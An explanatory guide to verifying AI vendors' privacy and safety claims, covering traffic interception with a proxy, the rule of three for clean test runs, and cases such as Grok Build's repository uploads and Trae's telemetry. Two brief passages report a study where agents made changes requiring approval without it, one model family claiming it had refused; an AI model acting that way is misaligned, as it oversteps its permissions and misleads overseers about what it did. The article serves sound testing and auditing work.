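# How to check the privacy and safety claims of AI product vendors

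## What vendors promise and what would count as a check

Companies that sell AI products make promises about how those products handle data and how they behave. Some say that their chat program "runs locally" or that their coding tool has "no telemetry". Telemetry is data that a program sends to its maker about its use or surroundings, beyond what the requested task needs. Some cloud services offer "zero data retention" (ZDR), meaning the vendor will not store prompts and outputs after answering, usually with exceptions. Other vendors say customer data is "not used for training". Vendors also promise that an agent, a program that lets an AI model click, type and run commands by itself, "asks before acting".

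Buyers mostly take these promises on trust, but they can check some of them themselves. If a program sends data it shouldn't, that data passes through the user's computer and network connection, where anyone with a laptop and some patience can look for it. This is local verification, which means checking a claim with evidence the checker can gather or compute, without relying on the vendor's word. Monitoring one's own computer can't settle promises about what happens inside the vendor's data centres.

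### Client, server and the wire

Most AI products have two parts, a client and a server. The client runs on the user's device as an app, a browser extension, or a terminal program. The vendor operates the server, which runs the model in most products. When a user asks a question, the client sends it to the server along with earlier messages and any attached files. The server runs the model on this input and returns an answer.

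Data leaving the device is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing, because a model on a remote server can only work on code that the client has sent it. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* compares the documentation of five popular coding agents as of July 2026, and none of the five is local. (Arize sells software for monitoring such agents, so it gains when people worry about them, but how the agents work is not in dispute.) The products differ in how much they send beyond what the task requires and in what the vendor does with the data afterwards.

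Nearly all of this traffic travels over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. Somebody listening in on the café Wi-Fi can see roughly which server the client contacts and how much it sends, but not the contents. The vendor has to decrypt the text before a model can process it, so a promise that data is "encrypted in transit" covers eavesdropping along the way but not what the vendor does with the text. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that it uses a Cloudflare service for its US and European addresses so that decryption happens inside the chosen region.

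The encryption also hinders honest checking, because a user who records their own network traffic sees only scrambled bytes. The usual remedy is an intercepting proxy, a program the user places between an application and the network to decrypt and record the application's traffic.

Checkers also use hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. One definition from NIST, the US standards agency, includes the property that makes hashes useful, which is that changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different hash. Two testers who compute the same hash know that they tested the same program, which a matching version number doesn't guarantee. A digital signature ties a file to whoever issued it. The vendor makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. NIST's glossary entry *digital signature* lists proof of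 origin and proof that nobody has altered the data, but not confidentiality. A valid signature also isn't evidence of good behaviour, because a vendor can validly sign a program that uploads the whole hard disk.

### Sending, storing, reading and training

Privacy promises can be misleading because sending, storing, reading and training on data are separate things, and a promise about one doesn't cover the others. Sending means the client transmits data to the server. Storing means the vendor keeps a copy after the answer is delivered. Reading means an employee or contractor looks at the data. Training means the vendor uses it in the process that adjusts a model.

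OpenAI's documentation has a table of the addresses to which developers' programs can send requests, with one column for training and others for storage. The training column says "No" for every address, but the storage columns vary a lot. For example, data at the address that holds ongoing conversations stays until the customer deletes it. A developer who hears "we don't train on your data" would therefore be wrong to conclude that the vendor doesn't keep it.

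OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also makes three separate promises to eligible customers: OpenAI will not retain their content after processing a request, staff cannot review it, and OpenAI will not train on it unless they opt in. A footnote excludes images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review. The promises cannot cover sending data to OpenAI because, as Arize notes, zero data retention governs retention and not transmission. The search company DuckDuckGo also addresses sharing. It writes that technical means leave Tinfoil, a company that hosts some of the models behind its chat service, unable to "read, retain, share, or train on" what users type. Whether a vendor shares data with another company is worth asking separately.

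### Where the evidence lies

Before testing a claim, it helps to ask where the evidence would be if the claim were false. The four possible places are the user's device, the traffic between client and server, the vendor's server, and the agent's behaviour.

| Claim | Where the evidence lies | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "No telemetry" | On the wire, partly in the program on the device | A request carrying usage data that the task did not need |
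| "Runs locally" | On the device and on the wire | The core function fails without a network, or prompt text turns up in outgoing traffic |
| "Zero data retention" | On the vendor's server | A stored copy outside the stated exceptions |
| "Not used for training" | On the vendor's server | Customer data in a training set |
| "Asks before acting" | In the agent's behaviour | An action of the promised kind that ran without approval |

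The rows simplify some of the claims. "No telemetry" is mainly a claim about what the software sends over the network, but a server can also count and log the ordinary requests it receives. Zed, the maker of a code editor, distinguishes between client-side and server-side telemetry. Users can switch off the client-side kind, but Zed's hosted AI features require the server-side kind, which Zed collects when people use them. A user could capture traffic for a week, see no analytics messages, and still not know what Zed collects on its servers.

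"Runs locally" looks like the easiest of the five claims to check, because a user can turn off the network and see what still works. LM Studio's *Offline Operation* lists what to expect from LM Studio, a desktop program for running AI models on one's own machine. Chatting with a downloaded model, chatting with a document and serving the model to other programs should all continue offline, while searching for models, downloading them and checking for updates should fail. But this test only shows that the program can work without a connection. It could still send data whenever it is connected, or save data while offline and send it later, so the user also has to monitor its network traffic with the connection on. A vendor may also use "local" to mean only that the model runs on the user's machine. Ollama's *Privacy Policy*, for a similar program, rules out collecting prompts or responses that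 users process locally but reserves the right to collect the app version and request counts.

Users can gather little evidence themselves about whether a vendor retains their data or trains on it. Their device sends the same data whether the vendor deletes it a second later or keeps it for five years. If a model later recited a canary, a unique marker planted in a file or message, that would be strong evidence that the model was trained on it, but a model's failure to recite the canary would prove very little.

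Checking a vendor's claim that its agent "asks before acting" means examining the permission gate, the part of the product that stops an action until a person or an automated check approves it. The evidence is what the agent did, and its own account is a poor substitute. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models through simulated office tasks and compared the database before and after each run. One model family made a change that required prior approval while reporting that it had refused. Anyone grading only the transcripts would have marked those runs as safe.

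### Turning a slogan into a testable statement

A slogan is hard to refute because it leaves so much open. The cure is to fill in the blanks until somebody could, in principle, be caught out:

1. The data. Prompt text, file contents, file names, hardware details and IP addresses are different things.
2. The action: sends, stores, reads, shares, trains on, or (for an agent) does without asking.
3. The product and its exact version, with a hash of the program where there is one.
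4. The type of account, since free, paid and enterprise customers often get different terms.
5. The settings, including the ones nobody touched.
6. The period.
7. The exceptions, copied from the vendor's own documents.
8. The observation that would refute the statement.

The result of a product test can depend on the version and settings. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, used to have a mode called "Ask before acting". Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now calls it "Manually approve", and its effect depends on which side panel the user has. In the classic panel, the user approves a plan once, and Claude then works through it on its own, checking back only for sensitive steps such as downloading a file. In the newer Cowork panel, there is no plan and Claude asks before each action. However, the Cowork panel starts in "Automatically approve", where an automated safety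 check lets actions through and the user sees fewer questions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* presents automatic approval as a new feature that users can switch off. A test report on whether Claude in Chrome asks first therefore needs to include the panel, the mode and the date.

The same guide also says that, in every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations, or enter potentially sensitive information into a website. This claim is nearly testable as written. Elsewhere, the guide describes the "Skip all approvals" mode as one in which Claude doesn't pause to ask. The two descriptions seem to conflict, so that mode is a good one in which to test the claim. A single unapproved entry of sensitive information in any mode, such as a made-up passport number in a web form, would refute it.

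### "No telemetry", worked through

GitHub's *Telemetry* shows a sample record of the usage data that GitHub's command-line program sends when a user lists their archived code repositories. The record holds the command, the option used, the operating system, the processor type, the program version, the time, and a device identifier. It contains no file content, but the identifier would let GitHub link commands from the same machine over months. GitHub offers a logging mode that prints the record on screen instead of sending it, which is more than most vendors do. A sceptic would still want to inspect the network traffic to confirm that the printed record matches what the program normally sends.

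LM Studio (2026) says in its privacy policy, last updated on 19 October, that its application "does not include telemetry or user-specific tracking". In the same policy, it discloses that update checks transmit the app's version and build, the operating system and the user's IP address. The company uses this data to deliver the right update and to understand the "software and hardware spread of our user-base". It also receives model searches in anonymised form, which it uses partly to see which models are popular.

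Is that telemetry? An updater needs the version and operating system to pick the right file, so on that purpose the answer is no. Studying the user base goes beyond anything the user asked for, so on that purpose it is yes. And the bytes are identical either way, which means that no capture can settle the argument. LM Studio has hidden nothing here, since all of this comes from its own policy. The trouble is in the word, and the way out is to drop the word and list the data:

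> During two weeks of daily use, LM Studio sends no prompt, answer, document text or file name to any other computer. This claim covers the version and hash recorded by the tester, on a Mac with default settings, no purchased cloud features and a model already downloaded. The app connects to other computers only to check for updates, which sends the app version, build and operating system, and when the user browses, searches for or downloads models and the software that runs them.

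The account type ("no cloud features purchased") is included because LM Studio also sells cloud models and web search. For those, it sends out the user's requests under a separate zero-retention promise. The list of fields leaves out the IP address because every internet connection reveals one.

The statement is false if a canary phrase from a chat appears in an outgoing request, an update check carries an extra field such as a permanent device identifier, or the program contacts an analytics company while the user is only chatting. Testers tend to forget to report connections they could not decrypt. These neither support nor refute the claim about content, so the accurate entry for them is "unknown".

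### Why one capture can refute and a hundred cannot prove

A single counterexample can refute a vendor's claim that its product never does something. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that the product's marketing said "nothing from your codebase" went to xAI's servers during a session. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) contradicted that claim with captures of entire code repositories leaving the machine. To count as a counterexample, the traffic must come from the product in question (GitHub warns that third-party extensions to its command-line program may collect data of their own), and the vendor's promise must cover the version, account and settings tested.

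Clean captures are weaker evidence, but they are worth something, and simple arithmetic tells how much. Suppose a product breaks its promise with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. One run comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs in a row all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. How large could *p* be before such a spotless series would be a real surprise? Take "surprise" to mean one chance in twenty:

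(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The bound is about 10% after 30 clean runs and about 1% after 300. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting zero complications, for use with more than 30 cases. The approximation is less accurate for smaller samples. For ten clean runs, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. After a single clean run, the exact bound is 95%, so the run rules out only failure rates above 95%.

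The bound is the largest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record. The likely rate is lower and may well be zero. Higher confidence takes more runs. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, calls for 99% confidence that a certain event happens in fewer than 5% of runs. That takes 90 clean runs, compared with about 60 for 95% confidence, and the protocol uses 96. Even so, an event with a true rate of 1% would have a 38% chance of never appearing in 96 runs.

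These numbers matter a great deal for agents, because agents misbehave irregularly. One of Khurdi's tasks involved a change that needed an approval board's sign-off, and the agent was supposed to stop and wait for it. The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs. A tester who tried the task once would have had an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong. At that failure rate, eight runs would all come out clean about a quarter of the time, and the tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of catching the problem. None of the tasks in the study led to damage on every run.

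### When the arithmetic misleads

The derivation requires independent trials, but software tests often aren't independent. Arize recounts that Grok Build stopped its uploads a day after the captures came out, with no change to the program on users' machines, because xAI's server had begun to return a new setting. Anyone who had run 300 tests that afternoon would have observed the same server setting 300 times. Repeating the same action on a client that follows fixed rules also adds no information, because the client responds the same way each time.

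Short tests can also miss data that a program sends only occasionally. A program that sends a usage summary once a week will pass 300 one-minute tests if they all run on a day when it sends nothing. Each trial would have to last a week, so 300 trials would take nearly six years. Results can also vary by account, since vendors often switch a feature on for some customers first. GitHub cautions that a different account or environment may change what its program reports.

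The remedy is to vary whatever might matter (days, accounts, machines, tasks) and to count only independent trials. If the server's settings can change between days but not within a day, 300 clean runs spread over ten days count as ten trials of the settings, and the upper bound on the share of bad days is 26%. Khurdi started every run from a fresh copy of the database so that nothing carried over between runs, which is good practice when testing any agent with a memory.

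A test that finds no failures may have missed some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone faced with a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If a method catches only a fraction *d* of the failures that occur, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*), so catching half of them doubles the bound. Searching still-encrypted traffic for a canary phrase catches none, so it gives no bound, however many runs the tester does.

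### Who can look

The three kinds of checker in this field differ mostly in what they can access. A user can examine their own device, account and traffic, plus whatever the vendor publishes, which gives them very good access to the client but almost none to the server. Users in the EU and the UK also have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a vendor holds about them, though a request can produce nothing for innocent reasons. LM Studio, for example, says it cannot fulfil such requests for local use because it cannot identify any one person's data.

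An auditor is an outside specialist, usually hired by the vendor. Auditors may read source code, server settings and internal logs, and question staff, within a scope that the vendor has agreed to. Depending on the law, a regulator can force the vendor to hand over documents and can punish false answers, but it opens few cases and works slowly.

More access does not always make for a better check. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models audits of AI agents and treats the chance that an audit brings a missed fault to light as a product of three numbers: the probability that the auditor catches the fault, the probability that they report what they find, and a factor for the quality of their evidence. The paper's figures are assumptions, not measurements, but the model is useful because it shows how one factor near zero ruins the result. An auditor with full access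 to a vendor's systems and a contract that forbids publication may do the public less good than a hobbyist who records an app's network traffic through a proxy. The hobbyist is limited by weak evidence. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of catching agent failures, describes this limit as "The record bounds the audit". A recording of network traffic, for example, can't show whether the vendor stored a copy of a prompt.

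The three can also work in sequence. European users may complain to their national data protection authority. If the complaint includes a dated capture, the program's hash and a precise statement of what the vendor promised, the authority can repeat the capture itself before asking the vendor for its server records.

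## Capturing the traffic of an AI program on your own computer

A traffic capture that others can repeat requires an ordinary computer, free software and a folder of disposable files. In July 2026, cereblab used little more than that to show that Grok Build, xAI's command-line coding agent, was uploading whole repositories. Most of these steps also work on other AI clients.

The main tool is an intercepting proxy, which reads the encrypted traffic between the program and the vendor's server. Before sending data, the program checks that the server has a certificate signed by an authority the computer trusts. The tester therefore creates a private certificate authority and sets the computer to trust it. mitmproxy, a popular free proxy, creates this authority the first time it runs. When the program tries to reach the vendor, the proxy answers with a new certificate in the vendor's name, signed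 by the private authority. The program accepts the certificate and sends its data, which the proxy decrypts, records and passes to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

Anyone who obtains the private authority's key can read the traffic of any device that trusts that authority. The tester should therefore remove the authority after the test, and preferably run the test on a spare or virtual machine.

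### The procedure in order

1. Record what you are testing. Write down the version, operating system, account type, settings and date, and compute the program's hash. Save a dated copy of the page on which the vendor makes its promise. cereblab published the hash of Grok Build 0.2.93, and a developer called wetlink replied that a second Mac had the identical file, with signs of the same uploads in its logs. Some programs update themselves between runs, so switch updates off or compute the hash again each time.

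2. Plant canaries. Build a throwaway project and put a different marker in every place whose fate matters: a file the agent will need, a file it has no reason to open, a fake password file, and the prompt itself. If the project uses Git, the system with which programmers track versions, add a file that Git ignores and one that you commit and later delete. Give some fake secrets the format of real ones. cereblab's had made-up values such as "CANARY7F3A9-DBPASS", so the test couldn't rule out that Grok Build removes keys it recognises by their shape.

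3. Route the program through the proxy. For many command-line agents, a few settings in the terminal are enough (example below). Others need more. Pye, in *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, surveyed seven coding agents for the security company Chaser Systems between July and September 2025 and found that some parts of an editor ignored its proxy settings. Pye therefore ran each agent alone in a sandbox whose only route to the internet led through the proxy.

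4. Run control tasks. Leave the program idle, then give it a prompt that needs no files, and only then a realistic task. The idle run gives a baseline. *Intercepting Claude Code CLI for Fun and More Fun*, a blog post from early 2026, shows Anthropic's coding agent contacting several servers before its user had asked for anything. One call was a version check, and others apparently looked for plugins. The marker in the prompt tests the method itself, because a cloud model has to receive the prompt. If a search can't find that marker, something is wrong with the search.

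5. Change one setting at a time, restart the program and repeat. This is easy to get wrong. wetlink first reported that Grok Build ignored two privacy settings in its configuration file, then withdrew the claim the same day, because environment variables on the test machine had been overriding the file. Pye deleted each editor's configuration and cache files and reset the project before every run.

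6. Search the captured requests for every marker, including the headers. Many programs compress or encode what they send, so unpack archives first. Pye could make out little of the traffic from Cursor, an AI code editor, because it uses a compact binary format and often a further layer of encoding. List such requests with their size and destination, and enter their contents as unknown.

7. Keep the raw logs and compute their hashes. cereblab tried Grok Build on repositories of about 64 MB, 600 MB, 3 GB and 12 GB but kept only the last log, so readers have to take the three smaller results on trust. Remove login tokens before publishing anything. The headers that Pye captured from Cursor included one.

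On a Mac or Linux machine, the core of steps 1 and 3 looks like this, where "agent" stands for the program's name and mitmproxy is already saving traffic in another window (`mitmdump -w run01.flows`):

```
agent --version
shasum -a 256 "$(which agent)"
export HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:8080
export SSL_CERT_FILE="$HOME/.mitmproxy/mitmproxy-ca-cert.pem"
export NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS="$SSL_CERT_FILE"
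agent
```

The last two exports configure the program to trust the private authority. Pye used both for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, the command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The code editor Zed uses the operating system's list of trusted authorities instead. Cursor needed the private authority added to that list and two changes to its network settings.

### What the lighter methods buy

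Full interception is the most work, and some questions don't need it.

| Method | What the tester learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full interception | Contents, size and destination of each request | Connections that refuse or bypass the proxy |
| Connection list | Which servers the machine contacts and, with some tools, how much it sends | Contents, and the purpose of traffic to a shared server |
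| Firewall that blocks by default | Which destinations the program needs in order to work | Contents of traffic to approved destinations |
| Running offline | Whether a function works without a server | What the program sends once it is back online |

A connection list works best when a vendor uses separate servers for separate purposes. Pye's survey ends with such a list for each agent, and in 2025 a user could spot Claude Code's telemetry just by looking for statsig.anthropic.com. The method fails when a program sends different kinds of data to the same few servers, as Cursor did with prompts, files and much of its telemetry. Grok Build's uploads mostly went to cli-chat-proxy.grok.com, which *Enterprise Deployments*, a copy of xAI's guide for company networks, lists as required for the model to work. A list of server names would therefore have shown nothing odd, but a count of all the bytes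 leaving the computer would have shown gigabytes going out.

A blocking firewall is the best choice for anyone who has to use a program before they trust it, because it protects data during testing. But blocking also changes what the program does. When Pye blocked Gemini CLI's telemetry server, the program made over a hundred more telemetry requests than before, and the volume it tried to send grew about 150-fold. Pye guessed that it kept retrying. Anyone who measured telemetry only on the blocked run would have greatly overstated it.

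Running a product offline tests the claim that it "runs locally". For a cloud agent such as Grok Build, this test shows only that the agent needs its server, which nobody disputes.

### The Grok Build test

cereblab tested version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login. The captures showed traffic on two channels. One carried the conversation with the model, and the other went to a storage address on the same server.

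When Grok Build read the fake password file, it sent both passwords word for word in a 48 KB request on the model channel. Any cloud agent has to send what it reads to its model, so the lack of redaction was more surprising than the sending. The program also packed the same passwords into an archive for the storage channel, which is harder to explain as necessary for the task.

cereblab then ran a control. The prompt told the agent to reply "OK" and read no files, and the marker from an unopened file did not appear in any request that cereblab could search. Someone who stopped there would have concluded that Grok Build sends only what it reads. But cereblab could not decompress the copy of the codebase on the storage channel, so the clean result covered only the model channel.

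Volume gave the next clue. cereblab filled a repository with 12 GB of random data, which compression can't shrink, and the agent never read it. The storage channel carried 5.10 GiB before cereblab stopped recording, with uploads still under way. Most of it went in 73 pieces of about 75 MB, and the server accepted every one. In the same session, the model channel carried 192 KB. In bytes:

5,476,083,317 ÷ 196,705 ≈ 27,800

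Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* gives a ratio of about 26,000 for the same session, probably because it divided a rounded 5.1 gigabytes by 192 kilobytes. A gibibyte (GiB) is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.

The headline ratio is specific to this test and would have been smaller if the repository had been smaller or the recording had ended earlier. 192 KB cannot hold 5 GiB of random data, so the model can't have received the files. The storage uploads also continued after the free account had used up its model quota and the server had begun to refuse prompts, so whatever their purpose, they didn't depend on the model answering.

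But the volume of traffic can't prove that any particular unread file left the machine. To test that, cereblab upgraded to a paid account, put a new marker in a file called never_read_canary.txt in a real codebase, and ran the agent there with a prompt telling it to reply "OK" and not to read or open any files. This time, the captured upload was a Git bundle, a single file that holds a repository and its history. Cloning the bundle restored four past versions of the project and 47 files, including the unread one with its marker intact. A second, unrelated codebase with a different marker gave the same result.

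The repository's history matters because it still contains passwords that were later deleted from files. The Hacker News advised users to replace any credential that Grok Build had read or that had ever been in the repository.

Before the bundle test, cereblab switched off "Improve the model", an account setting on xAI's website. The upload went ahead anyway, and the server's settings reply still had uploads enabled. That one result is enough to show that switching off the setting doesn't stop the upload. The 12 GB run used default settings, a free account and random files, and the later run differed in all three, so comparing them can't show whether the setting affects how much the program sends.

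### What cereblab did not prove, and one mistake

The write-up lists what the test did not establish. The test did not show that xAI trained on the code. The 12 GB run did not finish, so it shows that uploads of several gigabytes succeed but not that all 12 GB would have arrived. cereblab had not read all of xAI's documentation and said only that the install script and quick-start material did not describe the uploads. Other account types and settings might have behaved differently.

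Another gap is that cereblab did not test a file that Git ignored. The Hacker News concludes that such a file, if never committed, stayed out of the Git bundle, which is sound because a bundle contains only committed material. But if the agent read the file, its contents might still have been sent with the conversation.

cereblab also retracted an early conclusion that pointed the other way. A network monitor called nettop, set to watch only Grok Build's own process, had counted less than 1 MB of traffic. From this cereblab inferred that the large uploads were failing and that the program then deleted the files locally. In fact, a separate process handled uploads, and some of them went straight to Google's storage servers without touching xAI's. The monitor had counted correctly, but it was watching the wrong process.

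The folder on disk where Grok Build queued files for upload could also mislead, because it emptied both when an upload succeeded and when the program gave up on one. cereblab therefore withdrew an inference based on the emptying queue and relied on requests that the server had accepted.

### The switch-off and the company's replies

The uploads stopped on 13 July, the day after the write-up appeared. The Hacker News reports that cereblab retested the same program six times and recorded no storage uploads. The server's settings reply now included a flag called disable_codebase_upload, set to true, and another developer, Peter Dedene, reported receiving the same flag. All six runs received the same server setting, so the flag is better evidence of the change than the six captures without uploads. The uploads could easily resume if that setting changed, and a separate analysis found the upload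 code still in version 0.2.99.

xAI, by then part of SpaceX, responded on X under the name SpaceXAI. It said it never retained code from customers with zero data retention. Other users could type /privacy in the program to disable retention and delete data they had already synced. cereblab tested the command and found that it governs retention and does not block what the program sends. That matches what SpaceXAI had said about it, but a user worried about uploads could easily mistake /privacy for an off switch.

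Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded so far. In *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Gergely also quotes Musk as saying that some retained data helps with debugging and that "your privacy settings are always respected". Gergely objected that debugging doesn't require a repository's full history or a file of passwords.

Two days after the switch-off, SpaceXAI released the program's source code and issued a longer statement. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes its key sentence: "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." CyberInsider reports that this assurance covered users who had explicitly disabled uploads through the command-line program.

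SpaceXAI's statement can be true despite what cereblab found, because the "Improve the model" setting is on the website and Grok Build had other, separate switches. wetlink tested one of these, a line in the program's configuration file that disables codebase uploads, and found that uploads stayed off even with environment variables set to force them on. This supports the statement for that switch, but wetlink relied on the program's own logs and tested only one version, so "always" remains unproven. The statement also offers little reassurance to people who used the website setting or didn't know there was anything to disable.

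SpaceXAI also said it had switched off retention by default for all Grok Build users from 12 July. CyberInsider notes that the company has not said how many users the uploads affected, how long it kept the data or whether it will notify anyone. Willison had seen no official explanation of why the program uploaded so much.

xAI did improve its documentation. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) records that the company added a section on Grok Build to its security page on 28 July. The October version of that page, xAI's *Security*, says that users without zero data retention can turn off code retention through /privacy or the program's settings, and that a consent screen asks for permission to retain data. The section covers only retention and doesn't list which files the client sends. The page also describes a header on every API response that shows whether zero data retention is active. A tester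 can read this header in a capture to check an account's settings, but it doesn't confirm that data has been deleted.

### Tracing the original promise

The uploads are better documented than the promise they supposedly broke. The Next Web does not say where xAI's line about transmitting "nothing from your codebase" appeared. xAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok Build*, describes an agent that "runs right from your terminal", but this only describes where the client runs and does not rule out sending code to a server.

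Before the launch, *xAI enters the coding agent race with Grok Build*, an article on DevOps.com, made a similar promise. It called the tool "local-first" and said it sent no source code to xAI's servers, also without giving a source. Neither article leads back to an xAI page, so the wording should be credited to The Next Web, not xAI. The promise would also have been false from the start, because Grok Build's model ran on xAI's servers. Anyone preparing a complaint would need a dated copy of the vendor's own words, which is why step 1 includes saving one.

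### Telemetry switches that leave telemetry on

A year earlier, a similar capture raised doubts about Trae, a code editor that ByteDance built from Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). In July 2025, segfault22 reported in *Performance and telemetry analysis of Trae IDE, ByteDance's VSCode fork* that Trae kept sending data to ByteDance's servers after the user switched off all telemetry. The requests carried hardware details, lasting identifiers for the user and machine, and usage data such as which types of file were open and whether the window was in focus. segfault22 also reported that Trae sent batches of data more often with telemetry off than on.

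A reader who had watched the screen recording raised the best objection. Each time segfault22 changed a telemetry setting, Trae showed a message that the change needed a restart, and segfault22 dismissed it. The recording shows segfault22 closing and reopening the window, which might not have restarted every background process. segfault22 replied that the result was the same either way and that they had dismissed the message to change both settings before restarting. The reply is plausible, but a recording of a complete restart followed by a fresh capture would have been more convincing. Showing that traffic *increased* would also require several runs of equal length with the same activity in each.

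segfault22's summary includes no explanation from ByteDance. It says that posts about the findings on Trae's official Discord server disappeared and that a seven-day mute followed, apparently because words such as "track" triggered an automatic rule. One innocent possibility is that Trae's switch came with VS Code and controlled only the telemetry that VS Code's own code collects. That is a guess. Even if it's right, a user who turns off "telemetry" would reasonably expect the editor's maker to stop collecting it.

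Trae wasn't the only such case in 2025. Pye ran each agent through the same tasks on a small game project, where possible three times: with telemetry off, with it on, and with it on but the telemetry servers blocked. Chaser Systems sells a firewall for outgoing traffic, so it benefits from such findings, but the survey gives the versions, prompts and set-up needed to repeat it.

| Agent and version | How to switch telemetry off | Telemetry when off | Telemetry when on |
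|---|---|---|---|
| Junie in PyCharm (252.284.66) | Choice at first start | None reported | 6 requests, several over 20 KB |
| Gemini CLI (0.1.21) | Settings file | None reported | 8 requests |
| Codex CLI (0.9.0) | No setting found | No separate telemetry; a session ID and version number in ordinary requests | Not applicable |
| Claude Code (1.0.85) | Two environment variables | None reported | Almost 1,000 requests, 2.4 MB |
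| Zed (0.201.6) | Settings file or welcome screen | One request if switched off on the welcome screen | About 5 requests |
| Copilot in VS Code (1.103.1) | Editor setting | Requests to three telemetry servers | About 260 requests to four servers |
| Cursor (1.5.9) | No setting found | Not applicable | Apparently the same in both privacy modes |

These versions are more than a year old, so the table doesn't describe what the products send now. With so few runs for each setting, small differences in the counts don't mean much either.

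GitHub's Copilot behaves most like Trae. With telemetry off, it still sent six requests to two telemetry servers. The request bodies were empty, but the headers carried a client identifier and version details, so searching only the bodies would have missed them. The setting seemed to have no effect on traffic to a third server, run by Microsoft.

The number of requests is a poor measure of how much a vendor learns. Junie's six requests contained long lists of events, while Claude Code sent most events separately, each with identifiers and other metadata. Total traffic can also mislead, because most of the agents sent the whole conversation again with every new prompt or tool call. This alone made some agents' requests four times as large by the end of a run. An upload that grows with the size of the repository, as Grok Build's did, is a much stronger reason to suspect that the program is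 copying files.

cereblab compared Grok Build with three other agents in 2026. According to The Hacker News, Claude Code and Codex uploaded no bundle of the repository. Gemini uploaded none while idle, but it ran out of quota before finishing a realistic task, so its result is incomplete.

Cursor was not part of that comparison, and accounts of what it uploads differ. Gergely writes that Cursor indexes code on the user's machine and sends only embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the code for searching. But in 2025 Pye captured a request in which Cursor uploaded the readable source of a file, and found such uploads in both privacy modes. Cursor may have changed since then, or it may have sent files without storing them. Capturing the current version's traffic could show whether it still uploads readable source, but not whether Cursor stores it.

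### When a capture misleads

Some programs refuse the proxy's certificate because their makers have built in the exact certificate or key to expect. This is called certificate pinning, and it blocks real eavesdroppers as well as testers. cereblab was lucky that Grok Build didn't use it. A program may also refuse the certificate because it keeps its own list of trusted authorities, as many do. Pye needed a lot of trial and error to get most of the agents to accept the certificate. If nothing works, the tester can let that one connection pass undecrypted and record where it goes and how many bytes it carries. This record can still show something that needs explaining, such as a gigabyte sent during a one-line chat.

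An upload by another process is more dangerous because the program still works and the proxy's log still fills up, so nothing shows that traffic is missing. Pye's sandbox guards against this by forcing all traffic from inside it through the proxy, including traffic from helper processes. A rougher check is to compare the bytes in the proxy's log with a count for the whole machine, taken at the router for example. The two won't match exactly, but a discrepancy of several gigabytes would be hard to miss.

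Behaviour can also depend on the server or the account. In Pye's captures, Junie downloaded instructions that set which events to record and how large a batch to send. When Pye blocked that download, the program didn't even prepare the telemetry. Testers should therefore save each set of downloaded instructions with the rest of the traffic, so they can tell whether the program or its instructions changed. They should also note the account's age. Cursor put new accounts into a data-sharing mode and gave users 24 hours to change it before it began training on their data. Pye found no difference in the telemetry during that window, so a capture could not have revealed the deadline.

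Programs send some messages only after a rare event. Zed's single request from the welcome screen reported that someone had opened the app for the first time, so a tester who installed Zed last month would never see it. Claude Code sent an error report to Sentry, an outside error-tracking service, only because Pye hit a bug after signing in. Testers can trigger many such events on purpose by starting from a fresh installation, cutting the connection halfway through a task, forcing a crash, signing out and back in, installing an update, and leaving the program open overnight with the proxy still recording.

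## Measuring which third parties receive chatbot conversations

The Grok Build captures showed data going from one program to its vendor. A chatbot in a web browser can also send data to companies its user has never dealt with, because the page usually contains trackers, which are scripts from advertising and analytics firms that record what visitors do. A tracker might report that someone looked at running shoes on a shop's website, and the same script on a chatbot's page can report what the conversation is about.

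*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) explains how third parties can receive details of chatbot conversations without anyone planning it. Trackers routinely read a page's address and title. A chatbot gives every conversation its own page, with a title generated from the user's prompt, and the tracker sends that title like any other. These titles can reveal private details. Grok titled a question about the first signs of Parkinson's disease "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms", according to MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026), and Claude put a user's salary in the title of a chat about mortgages.

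### Testing many chatbots with one script

To compare chatbots fairly, researchers have to do the same things on each one. In May 2026, Bekos and colleagues ran tests from the eastern United States on 42 chatbots, including 17 for health, legal or educational questions. On the general-purpose chatbots, they created an account, asked about the weather in a city, opened a new chat, asked for a dentist in a named neighbourhood, and switched between the two chats. They started every session in a clean browser and accepted any cookie banner. Then they searched the outgoing traffic for the prompts and titles.

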